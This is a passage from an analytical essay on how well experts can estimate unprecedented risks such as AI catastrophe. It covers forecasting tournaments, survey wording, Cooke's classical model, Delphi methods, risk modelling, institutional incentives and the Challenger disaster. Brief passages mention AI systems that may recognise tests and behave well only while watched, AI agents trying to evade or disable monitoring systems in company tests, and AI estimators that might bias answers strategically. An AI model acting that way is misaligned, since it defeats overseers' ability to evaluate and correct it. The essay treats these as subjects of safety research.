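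Most of the expected agreement comes from the possibility that METR will not have reported the abilities by the end of 2030, which cannot be known until then. METR could report them at any time before that, but an early discovery would leave Blake and Yael further apart than before, even though it would alarm many other sceptics. The median sceptic said that it would raise her estimate tenfold, to 1%.

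Each side's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The worried group would lower its estimate to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, halved theirs. That would not change the median sceptic's estimate. Several more familiar topics were useless as cruxes, including whether AI would speed up American economic growth and whether the US government would require testing before release.

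These answers are fragile. For example, the worried participants estimated the probability of existential catastrophe if AI systems killed large and increasing numbers of people. When they spent about ten minutes on the question, their median estimate was 37%, well above their starting point. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17%, below their starting point, perhaps because some people expected early disasters to provoke a strong response. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence that anyone makes such conditional forecasts well.

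### Larger surveys and the wording of questions

The Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed technical and non-technical experts about AI progress, but even a large or well-chosen panel can be asked badly phrased questions. According to a forum post alleging a major flaw in the survey, respondents had to choose between slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, with no option for "none of these". Anyone who expected something else had to pick one anyway, and readers could mistake that choice for a prediction.

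AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences, has found much larger effects. In its late 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The 50% date for machines being able to fully take over every occupation was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they were 69 years apart.

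The researchers' answers about extinction were inconsistent in a similar way. The median estimate was 5% for AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. It was 10% among those asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control AI. The second scenario is one case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but quoting only the second result would make AI look twice as dangerous.

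The wording effect was greatest among the general public. In a survey connected with the 2022 tournament, people estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as one in a thousand, than when it used percentages. When a reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether the experts' figures might have the same problem, an employee of the institute replied that specialists with settled views and superforecasters used to probabilities were probably less affected. This seems likely, but even a much smaller effect could exceed the eightfold difference between the AI experts and the superforecasters.

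### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should disregard estimates of existential risk from AI. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, which roughly match Knight's counting, calculation and estimation, and that none of them works for extinction caused by AI. They don't object in principle to giving probabilities to unique events.

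Estimating a risk by counting past cases requires a suitable reference class, and AI has none. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but these are little help in judging whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that choosing a reference class always involves judgement, but say the difficulty is extreme for AI.

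A forecaster can also reason from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance that an asteroid will devastate the Earth even though nobody has seen it happen. They have recorded thousands of small impacts, can work out how much rarer larger ones are, and can use physics to calculate what size would ruin harvests worldwide. The danger from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

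That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A quarter of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at close to zero. Even without the most extreme answers, the estimates differ by a factor of at least 100. When Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons, they found speculation that anyone might offer, such as an AI system accidentally killing everyone by cooling the planet to help computers run faster.

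Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that track records can't show these judgements to be reliable. Suppose two forecasters always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would put a one-in-a-million danger at 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart confidently could take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule, and a trillion with another.

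Those figures depend on giving the two forecasters different questions, which means that luck in which questions each one gets can hide the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor's other assumptions held, roughly a thousand questions about events with a true probability below 1% would usually be enough to detect the difference under the first scoring rule. So exaggeration of rare dangers is easier to detect than they suggest. But the questions would have to be about ordinary rare events, such as bank failures or floods, and success in forecasting those might not carry over to AI.

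Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They say less about errors that would make the estimates too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom. They advise readers who insist on using the figures to trust the superforecasters over the AI experts. The tournament's accuracy results, which came out after their essay, give that advice little support, since the two groups scored about the same overall and the experts were more accurate on AI.

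### Decisions without agreed probabilities

The usual reply is that governments can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Suppose a safety rule would cost *C* and remove a fraction *r* of the risk of a disaster, that the disaster has probability *p*, and that officials value the loss at *L*. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the rule is worth having if:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*)

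A government that rejects the rule on these grounds is acting as if *p* were below the threshold, even if nobody has written down a number. A reader who commented on the essay made a related point, and asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be so confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk if nobody can estimate that risk.

The reply is sound, but it doesn't justify quoting a figure such as 3%, because a decision shows only which side of a threshold someone is on. The threshold also depends on *r*, the share of the risk that the rule would remove, which may be as hard to estimate as the risk itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also have a political objection that the formula doesn't address. They believe that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a reason they could not reasonably reject, and "some forecasters feel that the chance is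 10%" may not be good enough. Someone who would suffer in the disaster could answer that the government also owes her a reason for allowing the risk.

The thresholds show which policies depend on the disputed numbers. Suppose officials value the loss at $1,000 trillion, about ten years of world economic output, and each policy would remove a tenth of the risk. The last two columns use the groups' final medians in the adversarial collaboration.

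| Cost of the policy | Risk needed to justify it | Sceptics (0.12%) | Worried participants (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.01% | In favour | In favour |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | Just in favour | In favour |
| $10 trillion | 10% | Against | In favour |

The amounts are invented, but other amounts would show a similar pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. Several of the sceptics wanted to go further because they regarded even a 1% risk as high. One of them wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should prompt the same policy response as a 25% chance. But for a measure as costly as halting AI development, the choice could depend on whether the true figure is nearer 0.1% or 20%, and officials can't determine which from the forecasting records collected so far.

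## Methods for improving expert judgement

People who defend expert judgement can accept these forecasting records and still blame the way the forecasts were obtained. Specialists who give a number off the cuff are often overconfident, and a senior colleague in the room can sway them. *Structured elicitation* is a documented procedure for obtaining, checking and combining experts' probability estimates. Analysts have used it for nuclear reactors, volcanoes and foodborne disease. If it can turn poor opinions into good estimates, institutions can use it to make up for some of the missing experience with a new technology, and premise (4) of the case against experts would be doubtful.

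### Cooke's classical model

The *classical model*, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in 1991, is one of the most demanding of these procedures. An analyst begins with *seed questions*, to which she knows the answers and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a median, a low value that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These three numbers create four ranges, and over many questions the true answers should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The experts use the same format to answer the questions the analyst cares about.

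The *calibration score* measures how closely an expert's results match that pattern. If the truth lands in bin *i* for a fraction sᵢ of the *N* seed questions, and should have done so for a fraction pᵢ, the analyst calculates:

D = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

D is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that an expert whose probabilities were exactly right would get a D at least this large by chance. The analyst can read it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

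Experts could earn a high calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the *information score* rewards narrow ones. The analyst chooses an overall range for each question and works out the share of it, rᵢ, that each of the expert's bins takes up. The score for one question is:

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

She averages this over the questions and multiplies the average by the calibration score. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product, but experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

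Suppose three engineers answer 20 seed questions, each on a scale from 0 to 100, by giving a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. Anna's ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile are typically 60 points wide, Ben's 30 and Clara's 10, all centred near the middle of the scale. If an engineer's percentiles were perfectly calibrated, we would expect 1 true answer below the 5th percentile, 9 between the 5th and 50th, 9 between the 50th and 95th, and 1 above the 95th.

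| | True answers in each bin | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight (cut-off 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1, 10, 8, 1 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 31% |
| Ben | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 69% |
| Clara | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 1.76 | 0.0002 | 0% |

Clara expected the truth to fall outside her ranges on two of the 20 questions, but it did so on ten, so she is overconfident and gets no weight. Ben gets more weight than Anna because his ranges are half as wide and luck could easily explain his slightly worse calibration. Suppose Anna's answers about a new valve imply a 20% chance that it will leak more than the safety limit allows, Ben's imply 10%, and Clara's imply 1%. The weighted estimate is (0.31 × 20%) + (0.69 × 10%), or about 13%. A plain average of all three would be lower, at about 10%, because it includes Clara's answer.

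### Do the weights help?

Few real experts do as well as Anna and Ben. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications of the model were statistically accurate. But 25 of the 33 panels had at least one member who passed the usual 0.05 threshold, so the analysts usually had an accurate expert to whom they could give more weight.

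The experts who do best on test questions aren't always the most senior. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 seed questions and estimated patients' chances of dying within 30 days. Only two passed, both surgical residents (doctors still training as surgeons). A hospital that chose experts by seniority would probably not have picked them. Together they received 93% of the weight, which lowered the pooled estimates from 21–63% to 12–51%. Their success on 14 questions doesn't prove that the lower estimates were right.

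Performance weights beat equal weights in all but one of the 33 applications when tested on the seed questions that set the weights. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that comparisons like this favour Cooke's method, because they use the same questions to choose the weights and to test them, and judge the result by the formula that produced the weights.

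Researchers have answered the first objection by setting the weights on some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, a defence of the method's use for sea-level rise, cites an analysis of 62 studies that tried every possible split. Ten questions can be split in 1,022 ways. Performance weights still did better on the whole, though by less than before. Each split is a compromise, because the weights are unreliable if they are set on too few questions, and the test is weak if too few are left for it.

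Splitting the questions doesn't answer the objection about the formula. In the World Health Organization study *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, performance weights had the better combined score in 62% of cases because they gave narrower ranges, even though equal weights were slightly more accurate statistically. A health ministry dividing a budget may well want narrow ranges, but a regulator worried about an unprecedented disaster might prefer wider ones.

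Seed questions can also give misleading scores when their answers have a common cause. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) points out that a perfectly calibrated expert can get a very low score because a single anomaly affects many of the questions. For example, if an engineer answers 20 questions about river levels in an unusually wet year, the rain may make all 20 levels higher than the engineer expected.

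### Delphi and IDEA

The older Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, doesn't need seed questions. Experts give estimates and reasons anonymously, a coordinator sends everyone a summary, and the experts revise their answers over several rounds. Anonymity reduces the influence of reputation. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* criticises Delphi for forcing experts to agree. Coordinators can avoid this by reporting the remaining disagreement, but they still can't tell whether the revisions made the estimates more accurate or only more similar.

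The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi method. Experts study the question and make a private estimate, discuss their differences as a group, and then estimate again in private. The coordinator combines the second estimates. To reduce overconfidence, the coordinator asks each expert for four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest.

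Combining estimates helps because individual errors partly cancel, as they did when the 2022 tournament's organisers took medians. Errors that everyone shares don't cancel. If *n* experts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as good as that of this many independent experts:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, a panel of 272 is only as informative as about 3.3 independent experts, and no panel of any size could match more than 3.4. AI researchers who read the same papers and work with the same few systems could easily make errors this correlated.

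### What 272 AI risk specialists said

The largest recent application of Delphi to AI ran from September to November 2025. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. For each risk, they spread 100 points across five levels of harm it might cause within five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant something like a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or lasting damage to democracy worldwide.

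The table shows the panel's average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks it rated most severe, first if governments and companies carry on as they are, then if they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the danger.

| Risk | Current practices | Cost-effective efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
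| Competition between developers and states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | Under 10% |

Under current practices, the panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more, but Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing this kind of conclusion because the outcomes are probably correlated. The panel thought AI developers and governments had the most responsibility for reducing the dangers, and that users and the public were the most exposed.

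Saeri and colleagues describe these percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. Their participants were AI risk specialists with no demonstrated skill at forecasting. Some had volunteered, and volunteers may worry more than their colleagues do. Participants may also have been especially worried about the risks they study. After three rounds of feedback, they still disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, especially for risks with no historical base rates.

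The definition of catastrophe includes a $100 billion loss, which a large cyberattack or financial crash could cause without threatening humanity's survival. The panel's 21.5% therefore doesn't contradict the much lower extinction estimates from the 2022 tournament. The panel's results are mainly useful for showing which dangers specialists would tackle first.

### Estimating one parameter at a time

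Some researchers avoid asking experts for the size of a whole danger. They write out a path from an AI capability to a harm and ask about each part of it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe such a method and developed it mainly on cybercrime. The expected harm is the number of attackers, times the attempts each makes in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. Suppose 100 criminal groups make ten attempts each, an attempt has four steps with a 50% chance of success, and each successful attack costs $2 million:

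100 × 10 × 0.5⁴ × $2 million = $125 million a year

If AI raised the chance of success at every step to 60%, the total would more than double, to about $259 million.

Murray and colleagues link each parameter in a risk model to tests of AI models. For example, they might ask a specialist how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in writing a certain piece of malware with an AI model that could solve one particular test problem but nothing harder. They repeat the question for about five levels of difficulty, collecting the answers with the IDEA protocol. A computer then draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of total harm. Building one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the relevant crime.

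Splitting a risk estimate into separate probabilities makes mistakes easier to find. Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity specialist for review, and he objected to all three. He could hardly have found such errors in a single figure for the total risk. However, this test involved only one reviewer, in a field with many past attacks to learn from.

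In 2026, 22 specialists discussed what such models still lack. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. If one skill decided all four steps in the example above, they would succeed or fail together, so an attempt would have a 50% chance of success instead of 6%, and the expected harm would be eight times higher. Modelling these links takes a lot of work because even ten parameters form 45 pairs.

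The models also cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, so participants thought many of them give a lower bound on the risk. That is a problem for a regulator who wants to know whether a system is safe enough. Validation is the hardest gap to fill. Flood models can be compared with records of floods, but the AI catastrophes being modelled have not happened, and the models exist to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model separately and checking which assumptions change the answer most. These checks can expose fragile estimates, but an estimate that holds up under them may still be wrong.

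### Language models and insurers as estimators

Because suitable experts are scarce, Murray and colleagues also asked a language model to play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. Its estimates rose with the difficulty of the test problems, as they should, and changed sensibly when the imagined attackers or defences got stronger. The estimates also closely followed the trends and reasoning of one of two groups of human experts, which is a modest success because the two groups differed and nobody knew which was right.

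Five characters played by one model are also likely to share its mistakes, so by the formula for correlated errors they may be worth little more than one expert. Jackson and colleagues add that the estimators have the same kind of architecture as the systems they assess, and that more capable estimators might bias their answers strategically. Newer models may well estimate better, but only comparing their estimates with real outcomes could show this.

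Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, address a different problem: analysts can't put a probability on something nobody has thought of. They propose having one team write detailed stories of catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. An agency would publish the results, and the teams would repeat the process with new stories. The proposal follows an exercise that the US government requires of insurers. In one case, insurers had to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, given the street corner, the time of day and the wind.

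Writing such stories should help people notice dangers that past experience would not suggest. It is less clear that underwriters can judge how likely the stories are. The Atlanta exercise mainly asked insurers to estimate losses, which they can work out from the buildings and workers they cover. Their skill at setting probabilities comes from long records of claims, which don't exist for unprecedented events. Vivid detail can also make a story seem more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely because one more thing has to happen. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters independent. This may keep a persuasive story from swaying the underwriters' estimates, but it gives them no feedback on whether those estimates are right.

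### What seed questions can't test

The analyst could catch Clara's overconfidence because the analyst knew the answers to 20 similar questions. For an unprecedented danger, the analyst can ask only about related things that people already know, such as how quickly AI systems have improved or how often laboratories have had accidents. An expert who scores well on these questions understands the limits of her knowledge on familiar subjects. But the answer to the unprecedented question may depend on whether her theory still applies at all (the problem of argument failure), and her score is little evidence of that.

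One of Cooke's early experiments gives reason to doubt that this skill carries over from one subject to another. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* reports that teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better than their students on technical questions. The two groups did about equally well on general knowledge, and those scores did not predict who would do well on the technical questions. Users of the classical model therefore insist on seed questions from the experts' own field. Nobody can write such questions about controlling superhuman AI, because there are no known answers yet.

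Seed questions are still worth asking, because someone who is badly overconfident about familiar matters probably shouldn't be trusted with unfamiliar ones. Asking for a range can also help, as it did before the Castle Bravo test, when the designers' maximum was far more accurate than their best estimate. Good procedures can therefore remove some bad judgement and get more out of the knowledge experts have, but nothing so far shows that they can supply knowledge that nobody has.

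### Correcting course

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb, thought that no general plan could make technology safe. In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, he argued that useful and dangerous techniques are too closely connected for anyone to ban only the dangerous ones. He put his hope in day-to-day judgement and "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". This is less demanding than long-range prediction, because experts have to judge only the next step and can learn from the last one.

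Even an expert who is right 99% of the time has only a 61% chance of getting 50 independent decisions all right. Experts can learn from an occasional error if mistakes can be corrected, but if any mistake is fatal, those 50 decisions carry a 39% chance of disaster. Even John von Neumann reportedly favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union around 1950, which could not have been undone.

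David Collingridge described another obstacle, the *dilemma of control*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. For example, by the time there was strong evidence that leaded petrol was harmful, carmakers had designed engines around it and oil companies had built refineries to supply it. Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies whose faults would show up quickly and cost little to correct, rather than try harder to predict harm.

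Staged release applies this advice by giving a product to a few people first. OpenAI did so in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, publishing a small version in February and the full one in November. By the rule of three, if 1,000 people use a product without serious harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 victims among a million users. After 10,000 users without harm, the upper bound falls to 300 victims. But the early stages protect people only if the developer can still stop the release. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded.

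Resilience means being able to absorb harm and recover, whatever caused it. Hospitals with backup generators and paper records can keep working after a storm or a cyberattack without anyone having to predict which will come. Resilience is the best protection against surprises of moderate size because the same preparations help with many dangers.

All these methods depend on noticing a problem and responding before the damage becomes permanent. If that takes 12 weeks, a harm that doubles every four weeks will become eight times larger, which a society might manage, but one that doubles every week will become about 4,000 times larger. AI systems may also behave well only while people are testing them. Participants in the 2026 workshop worried that these systems can sometimes recognise a test, in which case an early stage without problems would be poor evidence about the next one.

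Correction fails if the first large error kills everyone or makes control permanently impossible, because nobody could then act on the lesson. Industries with catastrophic hazards therefore don't rely on estimates and correction alone. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and finds that all five combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against certain unacceptable events. Developers can't yet offer such strong guarantees for advanced AI, because the systems' internal workings are produced by training and nobody fully understands them.

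## How institutions select, train and reward experts

Structured elicitation begins with a panel that somebody has already chosen. Long before an analyst scores the panel's answers, universities and employers have decided who enters the field, what they practise and whose careers advance. Premise (4) of the case against relying on experts is that institutions don't make up for missing experience and theory. This premise would be hard to defend if institutions reliably found people with good judgement, trained them well, or promoted those who proved right.

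### Who becomes an expert

A ministry that needs advice usually starts by looking at credentials, which are weak evidence of good judgement on questions whose answers nobody can check. The choice of adviser then also reflects the preferences of whoever makes the appointment. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate civilian nuclear power, and critics complained that it was too lenient with the industry it was trying to build up. Congress separated the two roles in 1974.

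Experts also select themselves before any committee considers them. Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that people who worry about extinction are the most likely to take up forecasting it. Similarly, someone who thinks building superhuman AI is reckless is unlikely to apply for a job doing so. Forecasters and AI developers would therefore disagree about the risk even if neither group learned anything at work.

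AI developers employ pessimists as well as optimists. Business Today reports that Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI developer Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from misaligned AI within a decade above 10%. An alarmed researcher can work for a developer if she thinks careful people on the inside make catastrophe less likely. Developers mostly lose the people who think the danger is large and that working there adds to it, and some of them resign publicly. Builders can also turn against their own project, as the biologists who gave up work on mirror bacteria did, though little money depended on that work at the time.

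Surveys add another round of self-selection, because people choose whether to answer. About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey responded. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a comparably bad outcome. Based on the 38% figure, the share among everyone contacted could range from about 6%, if none of the 85% who did not respond agreed, to about 91%, if all of them did.

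Neither extreme is plausible, but a modest difference in willingness to reply can still shift the result. Suppose that 30% of researchers are worried, and that 20% of the worried ones reply compared with 12% of the rest. The worried share of respondents would then be:

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.12) ≈ 42%

AI Impacts tried to limit this problem by paying respondents and revealing little about the questions in advance. That should help, but the views of the majority who didn't respond are still unknown, and the bias could also run the other way.

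### Practice with and without a score

Few people get better training in probability than weather forecasters, who state a chance of rain every day and know by the next day whether it rained. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in the 1970s that when American forecasters gave a particular chance of rain, it rained about that often. Airline pilots can't practise on real engine failures, so they practise in simulators, where examiners grade them at least once a year.

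Nuclear operators train in simulators too, and the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 exposed a weakness of the method. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a misleading instrument reading made the operators think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted. The presidential commission on the accident found that nobody had programmed the manufacturer's simulator to reproduce those conditions. American plants have since installed simulators that copy their own control rooms, and operators can now practise that accident and many others, but still only those that somebody has thought of.

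AI companies have begun to build something similar. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that OpenAI described in October 2026 how it tests its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable them. Staff who run such tests quickly learn whether they would have caught the agent, but the tests cover only systems that already exist.

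Many newcomers to AI safety and governance train through fellowships that last 8 to 12 weeks. A fellow typically joins a mentor's project and hopes to finish with a paper or report to show employers. Some people in the field worry that this rewards fellows for producing something presentable rather than for admitting confusion. A fellow who spends three weeks asking whether the project rests on a sound argument has little to show for it, and the most confused fellows have the most to lose by saying so. This would matter less in chemistry, where a student can do useful work without re-examining the foundations. A reasonable counterargument is that people often come to understand a hard problem by doing research on it, and that without deadlines fellows might end up confused and with no papers. So far the evidence on both sides consists mostly of participants' impressions.

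AI may also be removing the junior work in which people used to acquire judgement. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, argue that novices can now produce expert-looking work without years of practice, while experienced staff increasingly supervise work that they did not do and sometimes could not do. Checking that work takes judgement, which people have usually formed in the entry-level jobs that AI threatens. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money immediately but may not notice the shortage of competent supervisors until years later. Rousse and Scapini admit that the early economic data are unclear. They propose a new kind of apprenticeship, in which novices use AI under the guidance of a human mentor.

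### Fame and publication

In Tetlock's study of political experts, those whom journalists consulted most were more overconfident than their less prominent colleagues. A likely reason is that audiences enjoy a clear story told with confidence, which hedgehogs (experts who explain events through one big idea) supply more readily than foxes (who draw on many). Attention may also make people surer of themselves, and we can't separate the two explanations from a correlation alone. The finding is also weak evidence about reactor engineers, because journalists seldom consult them.

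Feedback on a single event does little to discourage overconfidence. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and one expert forecasts 70% while another forecasts 95%. Under the squared-error scoring that Tetlock used, the overconfident expert has the higher average penalty, at 0.27 against 0.21. But the event happens 70% of the time, and then the overconfident expert's penalty is only 0.0025, against 0.09 for the other. An audience that remembers only that one prediction will therefore usually admire the overconfident expert more.

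Most researchers depend on publications rather than television. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, built a computer model of what happens when publications decide careers. Nobody in the model cheats or deliberately adjusts their methods to get ahead. Natural selection needs only variation, consequences for reproduction, and inheritance, and the model has all three:

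1. **Variation.** A hundred laboratories differ in the effort *e*, on a scale from 1 to 100, that they put into rigorous methods. Careful work is slower, so in each round a laboratory starts a study with probability 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*.
2. **Publication.** One new hypothesis in ten is true. A laboratory detects a true one with probability *W*, called its power, and wrongly supports a false one with probability *W* / (1 + (1 − *W*)*e*). Journals accept every positive result on a new hypothesis and reject every negative one.
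3. **Copying.** After each round, the oldest of ten randomly chosen laboratories closes. The most successful of another random ten founds a new laboratory, which inherits its methods with occasional small changes.

The formulas make it possible to work out what selection will favour. With power fixed at 80%, three laboratories could expect these results over 100 rounds:

| Effort | Studies started | Chance of supporting a false hypothesis | True findings published | False findings published |
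|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62 | 5% | 5 | 3 |
| 15 | 76 | 20% | 6 | 14 |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 8 | 60 |

The least careful laboratory publishes nearly nine times as many papers as the most careful one. It also publishes more true findings, because it runs more studies, but readers can't tell its 8 true papers from its 60 false ones.

Smaldino and McElreath ran each version of the model 50 times, for a million rounds each time. When they held power constant and let effort evolve, effort fell and the share of false findings rose. When they let power evolve instead, laboratories ended up with methods that supported every hypothesis they tested.

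Repeating other people's studies is the usual remedy, and Smaldino and McElreath tested it in a model under generous conditions. Journals accepted every replication, and each earned half as much credit as a new finding. If a replication failed, the original laboratory lost 100 times the credit it had gained from the paper. About 8% of laboratories' studies came to be replications, but the effort they put into their research still collapsed. Even when half of all studies were replications, the decline only slowed. A few careless laboratories escaped detection by luck, and because they had published so much, they were the most successful and the most likely to have their methods copied.

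The real data are consistent with this account but don't prove it. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this did not improve over the period, although methodologists had complained about low power since 1962. Competition for jobs also grew. Evolutionary biologists hired by the French research agency CNRS in 2005 had published an average of 12.5 papers, compared with 22 for those hired in 2013.

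Smaldino and McElreath accept that careers also depend on the quality of a person's work and the esteem of colleagues, which can be enough to keep standards up. The result also varies with how often new hypotheses are true. If half of them were true instead of a tenth, the least careful laboratory in the table would publish less than three times as much as the most careful one. Fields with good theory are therefore less exposed to the problem, because their hypotheses are true more often, but research on unprecedented technologies often lacks good theory.

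### Employers, funders and shares

Most people who know advanced AI systems well work for companies that sell them. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that almost 70% of new doctorates in AI went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Many also own shares in their employer. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Business Today reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when, in September 2026, their chief executives called for slower development and investors became alarmed.

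An engineer with $5 million in shares would lose $500,000 if a delay cut the share price by 10%, while the benefit of a safer technology would go to everyone. She may support the delay anyway, but an institution that relied on her to do so would be expecting a large financial sacrifice.

Medicine offers better evidence than AI on how much such interests matter, because researchers have compared thousands of medical studies. A 2017 Cochrane review led by Andreas Lundh found that industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were about a third more likely than others to reach conclusions that favoured the sponsor. This doesn't prove dishonesty, since companies may simply test their most promising products or choose comparisons that suit them.

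Researchers who study the dangers have interests too. Their grants often come from foundations that already take those dangers seriously, and some of them would lose their jobs if the risk were found to be negligible. Even a group that refuses fees can depend on the companies it assesses. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it takes no payment for its evaluations, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units companies use to meter the use of their models. METR can't examine an unreleased system unless the developer gives it access.

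### Challenger

Although NASA had skilled engineers, records of earlier flights and every reason to protect its crews, its managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put it near 1 in 100. Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident, points out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

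Better evidence was available from nearly 2,900 earlier flights by solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that a failure rate of 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that great care might bring it below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials seem to have mistaken a goal for a measurement when they replied that, because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

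Some engineers were optimistic as well. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the shuttle's main engines, put the engines' chance of failure at 1 in 10,000. NASA's engineers at the Marshall centre said 1 in 300, and an independent engineer consulting for NASA said 1 or 2 in 100. These are too few opinions to prove a pattern, but the lowest estimates came from the manufacturer and NASA's management, which both had a programme to defend.

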